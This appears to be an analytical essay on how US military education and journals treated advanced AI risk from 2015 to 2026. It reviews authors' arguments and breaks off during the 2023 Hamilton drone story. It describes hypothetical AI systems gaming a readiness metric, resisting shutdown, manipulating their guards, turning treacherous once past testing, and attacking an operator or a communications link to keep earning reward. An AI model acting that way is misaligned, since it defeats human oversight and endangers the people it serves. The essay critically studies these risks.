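# How professional military education has framed the risks of advanced AI, 2015–2026

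## What is professional military education, and what counts as advanced AI risk?

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling that officers receive at intervals throughout their careers, from the academies that prepare them for a first commission to the war colleges that prepare colonels and navy captains to work on strategy. The literature around these schools includes official doctrine on how forces operate, journals that the colleges publish, and papers that students write to graduate. Officers and scholars have used it to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) and what could go wrong with it. An advanced AI system might pursue a goal nobody intended, or people might lose the ability to stop it. How much attention military authors give to that danger, compared with more familiar ones such as a rival's weapons or faulty software, affects what senior officers will know to ask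 when offered such a system.

### An officer's schooling

In the United States, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets the rules for joint PME (JPME), the part that officers of all services must share. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) divides officers' education into five levels. Academies and other pre-commissioning programs introduce future officers to the services. Primary schooling, for lieutenants and captains, concentrates on specialist skills and tactics. Majors then attend a staff college, where they study how to run operations and campaigns. Lieutenant colonels and colonels study strategy at the senior level, which includes the war colleges. Newly selected generals and admirals attend a five-week course called CAPSTONE, which Congress made compulsory in 1986, and may later take shorter courses on high command.

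A war college resembles a graduate school of public policy more than a training ground. Resident students spend about ten months in seminars, case studies and wargames, and most leave with a master's degree. The Army War College teaches around 384 residents a year and enrolls roughly 482 more officers each summer in a two-year distance program. The National War College concentrates on national security strategy, while the Eisenhower School teaches the economics and industry behind a war effort. A service's own officers may fill no more than 60 percent of the places at its war college, so an Army student will share a seminar with sailors, pilots, civilian officials and foreign officers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it essential for the officers most likely to become warfighting generals to attend one of these ten-month programs. Many of the people who will later advise on military AI,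 or decide whether to buy it, therefore study at one of a few colleges.

Several bodies shape what the colleges teach. Congress lists some subjects in law, including joint planning and national military strategy. The chairman adds six broad learning areas, each college writes its own learning outcomes to fit them, and the Joint Staff checks the result through accreditation. None of the six areas mentions AI, although every joint program must teach "disruptive technology." A new subject can also be added to the curriculum as a "special area of emphasis." Any part of the Department of Defense (which many official texts have called the Department of War since September 2025) may nominate a topic, and if the chairman approves it, the colleges must address it for three academic years. They may do so within existing lessons, so two colleges can meet the same requirement with very different amounts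 of teaching.

The system is also being overhauled. Fletcher (2026), in *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued 33 directives for the colleges in November, effective immediately. According to the department's release, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026), standardized wargames and comprehensive exams will replace subjective seminar grading, commanders recently returned from deployment will fill new "Warfighter Chairs," and newly hired civilian professors will work on three-year contracts with no prospect of tenure. Civilian faculty do research as well as teach, so the overhaul could eventually change who writes about AI for a military audience, but it came too late to have much effect on work published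 between 2015 and 2026.

### Which texts carry authority

A warning about AI carries much more weight in a binding instruction than in a student's thesis. Binding policy ranks highest because officials use it to assign tasks and people must comply with it. Doctrine comes next. It is officially approved guidance on how a force operates, and it supplies a common vocabulary. Joint doctrine does not establish policy. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's test, a gap that can be filled only with words such as "shall" and "must" requires policy rather than doctrine.

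Doctrine notes rank a step below doctrine. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Notes and Guides*, a joint doctrine note is "pre-doctrinal" and does not necessarily describe a consensus across the joint forces. The Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1, on AI, is a similar document from a single service.

Journals cannot direct anyone to do anything. Refereed journals deserve the most weight among them because specialists examine the argument before publication. Articles for the US Army War College's quarterly go through double-blind review, in which neither author nor reviewer knows who the other is, according to the college press's *Publishing Guide*. College web outlets publish faster and with lighter review. *Write for Us*, the guidelines for the Army War College's online journal War Room, calls for pieces of about 1,500 words with hyperlinks instead of endnotes, and editors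 rather than referees decide what runs. Student papers deserve the least weight because students write them to satisfy a course requirement.

That order reflects official weight. Ranking by how much each reveals about what officers themselves are thinking would nearly reverse it, because policy and doctrine are institutional products, whereas students have some freedom to choose their subjects. *Tracing institutional change in the officer corps using textual data* (Libel and Hachey, 2025) reports that at one elite Army school, some students choose research topics out of curiosity and others respond to a request from Army headquarters.

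Officers' articles and theses usually carry a short notice that the views are the author's alone. Parameters' *About This Journal* describes the Army War College's quarterly as an official Army periodical, which the Army pays to print, but calls its articles "unofficial expressions of opinion." War Room requires the notice from authors who work for the Department of Defense.

Government authors must also clear their work before publication, and a reader could mistake clearance for approval. Reviewers at the Department of Defense look for classified or controlled information and for harm to the department's interests, but they do not vouch for the argument. The Uniformed Services University's *About Publication, Presentation & Poster Clearance* reproduces the 2008 version of the rule, which let an author who portrayed official policy accurately obtain clearance "even if the author takes issue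 with that policy."

If the Army War College's quarterly prints an article warning that AI could escape human control, readers learn that its author holds this view and that the referees and editor thought the case worth printing, but not whether the college or the Army agrees. The next issue may carry a rebuttal. To establish an institution's own position, one needs a text it has approved as its own, such as a directive or a doctrine publication.

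### Alignment, loss of control and capability

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and it can happen in very simple software. For example, a brigade might give a scheduling program the sole objective of raising the percentage of trucks that the maintenance database lists as ready. Repairing trucks is slow and uses up spare parts, so the program might instead close the open repair requests, which takes a second. The database would then show 100 percent and the program would have fully met its objective, even if a third of the trucks would not start.

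The brigade wanted working trucks but specified a different goal, so nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A more capable program would only have found the shortcut sooner.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The truck program is misaligned but still under control, because a sergeant who notices the problem can switch it off. A far more capable program might act to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not raise the percentage once it was off. People can also lose control of a system that is not misaligned, for example if a headquarters depends on it so heavily that nobody can run the supply chain without it.

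Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though authors define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of them. Both terms describe a system's ability and don't specify its goals. Ability matters to the argument about risk because a more capable system has more ways to reach a wrong goal, and its work is harder for people to check.

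As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. The date of a military article therefore matters a good deal. An author who called an ability speculative in 2016 may have been right then, but the same claim would be wrong today.

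### Six frames and one incident

A frame is the way a text defines a problem, which shapes the causes and remedies it covers. Six frames help to sort military writing about AI risk: rivalry with other states, unreliability, erosion of human judgment, escalation caused by speed, enemy tampering, and misalignment or loss of control.

In a hypothetical crisis, an AI system that directs a navy's patrol drones sends one across a maritime boundary, and the neighboring state shoots it down. Six authors could each explain the loss differently.

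| Frame | How the author explains the incident | What the author recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with other states | The neighbor has better AI, which spotted and tracked the drone before it could evade. | Field better systems sooner. |
| Unreliability | The system had learned from summer images and mistook the edge of the winter ice for the coastline. | Test more, and in more conditions. |
| Erosion of human judgment | The watch officer had the drone's course on screen for four minutes and did not check it, because the system had always been right before. | Train officers to question the machine, and give them time to do it. |
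| Escalation through speed | The neighbor's automated defenses fired at a trivial intrusion, and the navy's system sent more drones in reply before any commander knew. | Build in delays, and agree on ways to communicate in a crisis. |
| Enemy tampering | The neighbor broadcast false position signals, so the drone's computer placed it well inside its own waters. | Protect the signals, data and software. |
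| Misalignment or loss of control | The system's objective was to keep the neighbor's ships in view. It had the boundary on its map, crossed because the view was better there, and disregarded a recall order that would have ended the observation. | Change the objective, test what the system really pursues, and secure a way to stop it. |

Unreliability and misalignment are the easiest to confuse, because in both the machine does something nobody wanted. It helps to ask whether more competence would have solved the problem. Better image recognition would have kept the drone on the right side of the ice, but it would not have helped if the system had correctly located the boundary and crossed it anyway.

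The watch officer's mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It differs from loss of control because the officer had a working recall order and did not use it. In a loss of control, the officer would send the order and the drone would keep going.

Tampering requires an adversary who interfered with the system. It can overlap with misalignment, because an intruder might rewrite the system's objective. Rivalry differs from the other five frames because the feared danger is having too little AI, or having it too late. Faster fielding is a remedy for this, but it could make every other danger in the table worse. Many articles will mix frames. In those cases, the recommendations are usually a better guide to the main frame than the opening paragraphs, where an author may list many dangers before proposing a remedy for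 only one.

### Military writing as data

Researchers have treated this literature as evidence before. In a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *An Analysis of Defense Information and Information Technology Articles*, Smith (2009) examined two journals from 1993 to 2008, the Air Force's *Air and Space Power Journal* and the chairman's *Joint Force Quarterly*. Smith sorted their articles on information technology into categories such as information operations, interoperability and the internet, and tracked how often each came up. Smith assumed that the contents of a service's leading journal indicate what the service considers important. That assumption is reasonable but loose, because editors can print only what people send them.

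Libel and Hachey downloaded every research monograph that students at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies produced from 1985 to 2019, a total of 3,944 after they removed duplicates. They then ran a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Researchers name the groups themselves, and Libel and Hachey gave the label "offensive and defensive operations" to one that contained the stems of "enemy," "attack," "maneuver" and "defend." Its share of the collection fell from about 7 percent in 1985 to less than 1 percent in 2019, while the share for joint doctrine and strategy rose from about 3.5 percent to nearly 5. Libel and Hachey attribute the fall to the Army's turn away from large-scale battle after the Cold War, though they caution that this kind of analysis shows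 what changed but not necessarily why.

The method involves a good deal of judgment. Libel and Hachey tried models with 10, 20 and 50 topics and chose 50 because the results were easier to interpret, although the initial diagnostics favored 20. The method could miss AI risk, because a model would probably merge a theme confined to a few dozen of nearly 4,000 papers into a larger topic. Their collection also ends three years before the release of ChatGPT.

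Researchers can also study classroom teaching. For *Nuclear Enterprise* (2025), the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, surveyed 23 joint education programs about nuclear deterrence, and all reported teaching it to some degree. Researchers could survey programs about AI alignment in the same way.

Neither Smith nor Libel and Hachey set out to count AI risk themes. Without a systematic count, the following sections rely on a selection of articles, doctrine and course material. This selection can show that an author made a particular argument in a particular journal and year, but not what share of the literature that argument represents. It may well exaggerate how much officers write about AI. Of the 50 items in the online listing of Joint Force Quarterly from April 2025 to September 2026, only three name AI in the title or summary. The rest range from Arctic sea lanes to battlefield medicine,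 although some may discuss AI in the full text.

Keyword searches can mislead too. An author can describe the truck program's behavior without using the word "misalignment," so failing to find a term is weak evidence that the idea is missing. Searches also return irrelevant matches. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want "a fully aligned PME/Talent Management system," which has nothing to do with AI, and "control" appears constantly in military prose as part of "command and control."

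Some of the record is also not public. The Department of Defense does not require students to submit assignments for review if the work stays inside the college, so those papers leave no public trace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell the colleges to use classified material where appropriate. A seminar may have discussed AI systems that resist shutdown at length without anyone outside the college knowing.

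## How did military journals treat AI risk from 2015 to 2022?

In 2017 Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan, a student at the Army War College, argued in the college's online journal War Room that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity without intending any harm, and that US strategy should plan for that possibility. The site now displays an August 2026 date above the essay, "A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War," but Sullivan probably wrote it in the first half of 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT was released. He calls Barack Obama a former president, which places the essay after January 20, 2017, and he signed it as a member of the resident class of 2017.

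### Sullivan's five premises

Sullivan first tried to persuade readers that superintelligence was realistic. The essay opens with an informal 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants rated superintelligent AI more likely to cause human extinction over the next century than nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Sullivan then argued that if computing power kept growing exponentially, a desktop computer would have more of it within thirty years than all the human brains in history combined. Such a machine might acquire "some degree of sentience" and start rewriting its own code, with each version better at the job than the last. Writers call this runaway process the technological singularity. Sullivan thought the best reason to expect it was the harm that could come from wrongly assuming it would never happen.

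The next premise is that developers will build this AI without effective limits. Sullivan thought controlling it would take "godlike omniscience," because developers would have to give it a goal that stayed right under all future conditions and predict everything it would do. Sullivan also argued that isolating the machine would not help because it could manipulate its guards, drawing examples from the film *Ex Machina* and the television series *Westworld*.

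Sullivan also expected private companies to get there before any government. They had the money and the users, and their engineers could carry ideas from one firm to another. The fourth premise is that these companies' interests are not "aligned" with those of the United States, since they operate worldwide and answer to shareholders. Washington was therefore unlikely to be able to steer research away from superintelligence. (This is a different use of the word from the one in AI safety.)

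The last premise is that the result will threaten human existence, and Sullivan described two ways this could happen without malice. The first is competition for resources. Borrowing a joke from Elon Musk, Sullivan imagined a strawberry-picking robot so devoted to its task that it covers the world in strawberry fields and leaves no room for anyone else. The second is self-protection. Sullivan reasoned that a sentient machine would want to survive and might go to war with people if it took even one interaction to mean that they endangered it.

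Sullivan asked for a strategy that would define the security risks of AI, shape and control its uses as far as possible, and hedge against a hostile, uncontrolled AI. The essay does not discuss which agency should do this or what a hedge would involve.

### Which steps hold

The forecast about desktop computers is wrong even by its own assumptions. Moore's law is the observation that the power of a microchip doubles every 18 to 24 months. At the faster rate, power doubles 20 times in thirty years, which is an increase of about a million times. Even if a desktop in 2017 had already equaled one human brain, a desktop in 2047 would equal only about a million. More than 100 billion people have lived, so the forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

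Sullivan conceded that raw computing power does not amount to superintelligence, and relied on sentience to get from one to the other. The argument doesn't need sentience, because a program must be good at writing AI software to improve itself, and it could have that skill without being aware of anything. The premise is stronger without either Moore's law or sentience, because it then depends on how well AI can do AI research, which people can measure.

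The harm that could come from being wrong justifies some preparation. But a defense secretary cannot use this argument to decide how much, because Sullivan admitted that nobody knows the probabilities, and the same reasoning would apply to any catastrophe someone can imagine.

Sullivan's argument that nobody could control the singularity because it is "an unintended event, by definition" is weak. Nothing in Sullivan's own account of a self-improving machine makes it unintended, and a company could set out to build one. Sullivan also made a good argument about limits, which is that people struggle to write down a goal that never goes wrong. Even the truck-readiness program described earlier, a very simple piece of software, has this problem. Still, designers do not need a goal that never goes wrong if they can correct it later, so a great deal depends on whether the machine would allow correction.

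Self-protection is therefore the most important step in the essay's argument, but Sullivan wrongly attributed it to sentience. A machine needs only a goal to resist being switched off, and a more capable version of the truck program would have one. Correcting the reason does not remove the danger, but a war would also require a machine powerful enough to fight one and unable to find an easier way to keep running. Sullivan's advice that it would "probably be best not to try and unplug it" is hard to reconcile with a strategy of controlling AI as much as possible.

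The argument about competition for resources needs the least revision. It requires a goal with no stopping point and a machine capable enough to pursue it far, and it does not rely on feelings or on any forecast about microchips. Sullivan was also right that companies would lead. The claim that governments could not restrain them is weaker, because governments regulate banks and oil companies, which are also transnational and profit-seeking.

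### The weapon that nobody can recall

Most readers of military journals would have known a different AI debate, about weapons that choose their own targets. Caton surveyed these weapons for the Army War College in 2015, and the director of its Strategic Studies Institute wrote in the foreword that US operations were already setting precedents for how the world would use them. By December 2017, Payne took for granted in *Lethal Autonomy* that most military leaders had heard of the technology and of the "vocal opposition" to it.

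In a 2017 article in Military Review, the Army's professional journal, Amitai Etzioni, a professor of international relations, and Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, reviewed the arguments for and against autonomous weapons. Supporters said the weapons would need fewer soldiers, reach places soldiers could not, and keep fighting after an enemy had cut their communications. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought robots might behave more humanely than people because designers need not give them an instinct for self-preservation, so they would have no reason to shoot before confirming a threat.

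Arkin took nearly the opposite view from Sullivan in the May–June issue of the same year. Arkin is right that nobody has to build fear into a machine, so a robot need not panic. But a robot that must survive to finish its mission still has a reason to protect itself, so the argument resolves only part of the problem.

Opponents of autonomous weapons worried about law and responsibility. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey expected machines to have great difficulty telling civilians from combatants. The ethicist Robert Sparrow pointed out that the laws of war require someone to answer for civilian deaths, and that a machine acting on its own decisions might leave nobody to blame.

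The Etzionis came closer to discussing AI control than either. They defined autonomy as a machine's ability to act on its own deliberations, "beyond the instructions and parameters" that its makers and users provided. They accepted that any autonomy brings "some loss of human control" and saw no way to reverse the trend. But they wanted governments to act on a much narrower danger, a weapon on a mission that nobody could abort. If it malfunctioned and headed for a city, its owners could not stop it. It could also go on killing after both sides had made peace, like a forgotten landmine.

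States would cause this danger by choosing to deploy such weapons, and the Etzionis explained why a sensible government might be tempted to do so. A threat to retaliate is more believable if the person making it cannot back down, so a weapon that nobody can call off would make a red line very credible. The Etzionis nevertheless proposed an international ban, which they hoped states could later extend to weapons with a high but incomplete degree of autonomy. The ban would focus on deployment and mass production, because small workshops could hide research from inspectors. The Etzionis were somewhat encouraged by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which already required designs that allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

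The Etzionis and Sullivan both feared a machine that people could not stop. The Etzionis described a bomber that nobody could recall because its engineers had left out the means to do so, while Sullivan described a superintelligence that worked to prevent its own recall. A treaty requiring every weapon to carry an abort command would solve the Etzionis' problem, but it would do little about a machine that ignored the command or got around it.

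Other officers argued for less human involvement. In June 2017, for example, an Army major at the Naval War College submitted a paper titled *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Take the Human Out of the Loop* (Del Re, 2017).

### Hyperwar

The idea that spread furthest was hyperwar, war so fast that people would hardly take part in the decisions. It came from John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition. They published "On Hyperwar" in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes their definition, in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The loop is Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains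 an advantage.

Husain explained the idea in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said AI would shrink the cycle until it became almost impossible to keep people in it "in most places." Commanders would still supply the intent, and people would still choose whether to start a war, but machines could do much of the fighting. He warned that "too little human control, too soon" would compromise safety and transparency, while too much would leave the United States vulnerable to faster enemies. The pressure to reduce human control came from rivals, above all China, which had just published a plan to dominate AI by 2030. Husain's main remedy was for the United States to "be the best in AI research."

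Husain named the right trade-off but did not explain how a commander would find the balance. The plan also depends on an assumption that Sullivan had rejected, that machines will do what the commander meant. If machines carry out a commander's intent at a speed nobody can follow, an error that a staff officer might have caught in an hour would spread through the whole operation in seconds.

The technologies that Husain urged the government to fund included natural language understanding and predictive maintenance, and SparkCognition sold products in both fields. Allen was on the company's board by 2018. These commercial ties are a reason for caution about the urgency of the advice, but they don't refute the argument about speed, which many people without shares in an AI company also find persuasive.

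Allen and Husain returned to the subject in August 2018 and added a political risk in *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute. If a country loses machines instead of soldiers, its leaders may find wars easier to justify, and they might take advantage of that until somebody retaliates and the fighting escalates. Allen and Husain left open whether this would happen. They recommended staying nimble and investing more in learning, research and development. That might help the United States win such a war, but it would hardly make one less likely to start.

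A journal of Taiwan's defense ministry published the article in Chinese as *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (Allen and Husain 2019). Husain and Allen also presented the idea in the Indian magazine *Force*, where they forecast "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the work of waging war.

### General AI as a wild card

In the Marine Corps Gazette (2020), Thomas Linn, a retired Marine lieutenant colonel who taught at the Naval War College, wrote that Marines would need AI for "hyper-war." He had more concrete evidence to cite than Sullivan did. In 2018, six unmanned boats had navigated off Wallops Island, Virginia, by communicating with each other, and China had just paraded a hypersonic missile too fast for human defenders to intercept. Linn feared that the United States would fall behind because China was pursuing AI through its whole government, and that the United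 States was making this worse by letting its forces shrink and age. He wanted the Marine Corps to build close ties with AI companies, test their products in harsh conditions and teach Marines far more about the technology.

Linn devoted one paragraph to artificial general intelligence, calling it a "wild card." Linn cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who saw a 50 percent chance that someone would build it in 2029, and other estimates that averaged about 2099. "Research will likely surprise us," Linn concluded. That fairly summarized the disagreement over the date, but Linn did not ask what such a machine might do or whether Marines would be able to control it.

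In *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art*, a monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Major Michael Pritchard (2019) argued that the United States had no theory of how to fight with AI. He warned that the Army would buy the wrong equipment and then use it with doctrine that did not fit, like the French army that failed to grasp the advantage of its own new rifle before it lost to Prussia. Pritchard blamed a habit of treating AI as a technical matter and the assumption that a person would always be in the loop. He argued that Chinese experiments with autonomous forces made the lack of a theory more dangerous.

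Pritchard's remedy was a concept called "grip," meant to help commanders picture their relationship with an AI system at any moment. It has two scales. Autonomy measures how much authority the AI has to decide and act, from needing a person's approval for each action to acting without any possibility of human intervention. Role-exchange measures how much of a staff's planning the AI takes over, from working through a set procedure to helping define the problem. The scales form a grid with four quarters, and the AI's authority is greatest where both are high. A commander would tighten or loosen the grip by moving around the grid. Pritchard wanted to extend mission command to cover these moves. Under mission command, a commander states the intent and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out.

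This is a useful way to think about delegation, and it treats the human role as something a commander can change during a battle. But Pritchard's analysis depends mostly on two assumptions, one of which is that engineers had already secured the AI against hackers and established its "conformance, and trust." Mission command depends partly on trust, so this assumption leaves the hardest question out of the analysis. Pritchard made it while noting that recent cybersecurity tests of weapons had been disasters.

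Pritchard's other assumption was that human-level AI lay outside the study because it did not exist. That is reasonable for a student with a year to write, and Pritchard acknowledged that the findings would be "no longer valid" if human-level AI or a singularity arrived. But Pritchard defined the subject as narrow AI "as it becomes more general," so the systems that commanders were learning to control would move steadily toward the kind that the theory did not cover.

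A year later, Antulio Echevarria's *The New Unequal Dialogue* (2020), published in Military Strategy Magazine, set the singularity aside for a different reason. Echevarria reported that most experts thought it "still in the distant future" and complained that it had taken up a "disproportionate amount of our attention." He saw a more immediate danger in AI that could analyze data well enough to strengthen the advice generals give to politicians. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told the Senate that stabilizing Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and civilian leaders dismissed the estimate as one man's opinion. A general's estimate would be much harder to reject if an AI system's predictions supported it, and politicians might stop using their legal right to decide.

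In this account, the machine works as intended, but civilians lose control over the military because people defer to a system with a good record. Echevarria had no firm remedy. Civilian leaders could buy their own analysis, but that might start an arms race in predictions and give the companies selling them a say in strategy. Echevarria ended by calling for ways to offset the military's advantage and asking whether the military should have some power of veto.

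The complaint that general AI gets too much attention may have been fair for newspapers and films, but it does not fit Linn, who gave the subject a paragraph, or Pritchard, who gave it a few sentences and a footnote. The forecast that general AI lies in the distant future is much harder to defend than it was in 2020 because of the abilities AI models have gained by 2026.

### Alignment reaches the weapons debate

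Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) explained to general readers why machine-learning systems so often do what their designers told them to do instead of what the designers wanted. Major Benjamin Zeskind, an Army lawyer, applied the book to autonomous weapons in *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem*, a review published on May 5, 2025 by the Lieber Institute, West Point's center on the law of war. The review is too late to be evidence of what officers were writing before 2022, but it shows how the alignment problem fits into the debate that the Etzionis had described.

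Christian hardly mentions war, so Zeskind supplied the military examples. One of the book's own examples is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an AI system that learns by collecting points may wander for a long time without scoring any. If designers rewarded it for staying alive instead, it might find a safe spot and stand there forever, earning its reward without making progress in the game.

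Zeskind asked what this would mean for a weapon that has to follow a commander's intent, which may change every day, sometimes in a single phone call. Programmers would have to turn each change into numbers and test the result repeatedly before the next one. The law adds another difficulty, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and governments have deliberately avoided reducing that judgment to a formula. Two strikes that look identical from the air could differ in legality because of facts that no sensor can detect.

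The danger is a weapon that does exactly what it was told when its instructions poorly express what its commander wanted. Developers and commanders cause this together by handing over judgments that they cannot write down. Zeskind repeated the book's recommendation that designers make a system err against "irreversible" or "high-impact" actions when it is uncertain, and wanted a person to stay in or on the loop. Zeskind went beyond asking who is to blame after a bad strike and asked how the machine came to have the wrong aim.

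Zeskind was less reliable on how the training works. In the review, Zeskind described developers correcting a system by turning knobs, and asked who should be trusted to turn them. In modern machine learning, an algorithm makes those adjustments automatically, millions or billions at a time. People still choose the examples and the measure of error, so the question of who decides is still a good one. The weapons in the review misunderstand their orders, but Zeskind left out systems that resist correction, the part of the alignment problem that had troubled Sullivan most.

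### What became of Sullivan's argument

Between 2017 and 2021, some military authors shifted from asking whether to use AI to asking how to use it properly. The Etzionis had looked for something to ban, while Pfaff, an Army War College professor, examined the ethics of buying the technology in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020). Coffey, an Army officer at the Naval War College, called ethics the "key to operationalizing" AI-enabled autonomous weapons in *Ethics* (2021). Husain (2021), writing for the National Defense University's NDU Press, still predicted conflict so automated that it would end up "minimizing human control over most decisions." These are only a few articles, but growing competition with China and working prototypes would both have pushed authors toward questions of how to use AI.

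Sullivan's essay drew one comment on War Room's site. The reader liked it and suggested a sixth premise, about how comfortable young people are with technology, but did not dispute the other five. Linn, Pritchard and Echevarria all mentioned machines of the kind Sullivan feared, but set them aside for reasons of timing and scope. None of them addressed the claim that people cannot write a goal that stays safe in every circumstance, which was the best part of the essay and did not depend on predicting when superintelligence would arrive. In spring 2023 the Marine Corps University's journal, JAMS (2023), gave much more space to the far future of AI when it printed a two-part article by Ben Zweibelson that began with "The Singleton Paradox."

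## What have military journals said about loss of control since 2023?

In 2023, an article in a Marine Corps journal, the National Intelligence University, the editor of Joint Force Quarterly and an Air Force colonel all raised the possibility of people losing control of AI. The colonel attracted the most attention, by describing an experiment that had not taken place. The Marine Corps article was the longest discussion of the subject, and its author wrote about it again in 2026, giving a much shorter timetable.

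### One ruler for the world

In *The Singleton Paradox*, Ben Zweibelson (2023) asked what would become of war if a single AI system took charge of everything. Zweibelson, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan who now directs an innovation group at US Space Command, took the word "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, able to solve every major problem of global coordination. That definition would fit a world government as well as a machine, and it does not specify whether the ruler is benevolent. Zweibelson thought no dictator or empire had ever become a singleton because people are not intelligent enough, so he expected a singleton to be superintelligent. He allowed for genetically altered people and cyborgs but wrote mostly about AI.

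Zweibelson's argument begins with a hypothetical arms race in which the United States, Israel and China are all close to building a superintelligent AI. The first system built might treat the others as threats to its control and try to stop them, by persuading their governments to give up or by striking first. Zweibelson feared that nuclear deterrence would not prevent this. Deterrence has held partly because the people on both sides share a human outlook, and a machine might weigh the same threats quite differently.

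He also doubted that anyone could contain such a system, since a lesser mind cannot design a prison for a greater one. That reasoning is too quick, because greater intelligence would not by itself let a system escape complete isolation. But nobody would build a superintelligence and keep it isolated. To be useful, it would have to advise people, write software or run equipment, and any of these would give it some influence over the outside world.

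Zweibelson also borrowed Bostrom's idea of the "treacherous turn," but used the phrase more loosely, for any AI that goes against its creators' wishes. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it refers to an AI system that behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and stops behaving well once they no longer can. Bostrom's version is more troubling for a military that relies on testing, because such a system would pass its tests.

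### Why theories of war would fail

Western officers generally learn that technology changes how people fight but not what war is, which is organized violence for political ends. That remained true when aircraft carriers displaced battleships and when nuclear weapons gave states far more destructive power, because people still chose the ends and used the weapons as tools. A singleton, meaning a single AI powerful enough that no one could check it, could choose its own ends, and they might make no sense to the people who built it.

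Zweibelson compared war to money, which works only while people believe in it. Banknotes with Saddam Hussein's portrait became worthless when people stopped believing in them. He suggested that war could become a dead idea in the same way if a singleton settled every dispute. War might also continue in a form that people could not perceive, just as ants in a museum colony cannot know that they are not in the wild.

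Existing theory covers more of Zweibelson's scenario than he allowed. Clausewitz's readers would recognize three states racing for a decisive weapon, each tempted to attack before a rival finishes. The theory fails only once no person or government is deciding anything. Zweibelson also wrote that nobody can see past the moment when a singleton takes over, yet he expected it to eliminate rivals and use up the Earth's resources. Those forecasts have a better basis than he gave them, because the reasoning behind Sullivan's strawberry-picking robot applies to almost any goal.

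He recommended research and debate rather than a policy. He considered an international alliance to prevent singletons the most far-fetched outcome, because countries have a poor record of giving up powerful weapons and an AI project emits no radiation for inspectors to detect.

### Losing control of ordinary systems

Mark Bailey argued that an AI system could escape its operators' control without ruling the world in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, a short paper for National Intelligence University dated March 1, 2023. Bailey, who chaired a department at the university and was a major in the Army Reserve, urged the intelligence agencies to address three problems "inherent in all AI systems" before deploying any. His views did not represent those of the agencies.

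The explainability problem is that people cannot reconstruct why a neural network made a decision. If a human driver swerves to avoid a child and injures the passengers, a jury can follow the driver's reasons. If a self-driving car does the same, investigators find millions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which explains why it swerved.

Bailey defined the alignment problem as people's inability to ensure that AI behaves according to human ethical standards. The usual definition concerns whether AI does what people intend, so a targeting system that faithfully carried out an unlawful order would be aligned in the usual sense but misaligned in Bailey's.

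The control problem is people's inability to influence AI systems that can handle many kinds of task. In 2023 most of the agencies' systems did one job each, and a person could check the result. Bailey expected agencies to connect these systems until they were mostly interacting with each other. One program might flag a ship, a second might move a satellite to watch it, and a third might draft a warning. An analyst who approved the warning would be checking only the last of three decisions. Bailey concluded that keeping a human in the loop (deciding on each action) or on the loop (able to veto it) was "unsustainable" as a long-term safeguard. His argument depends on speed and complexity, so it applies even if nobody builds AGI.

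Bailey used the technical term "mesa optimizer" loosely. Researchers use it for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its trainers intended. Bailey applied it to AI systems in general, many of which don't search in this way. His example from biology is good, though. Worker honeybees normally raise the queen's offspring, but some lay eggs of their own, which hatch into males that eat the hive's food and do no work. Natural selection produced the workers, yet they acquired an interest that conflicts with the hive's.

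He wanted agencies to understand how a system reaches decisions before they use it, and international norms to severely restrict AI weapons. He also thought treaties could not stop the technology from spreading. His views on norms and treaties are compatible if the norms govern use, since a country can have the technology and still be deterred from using it.

### The drone that nobody simulated

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes the story he told. In his story, an AI-enabled drone in a simulation earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to fire. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. Its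 trainers then penalized it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

No such simulation took place. After the society's summary of the talk spread on social media, the Air Force denied running one. On June 2, the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke," according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society in a statement quoted in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

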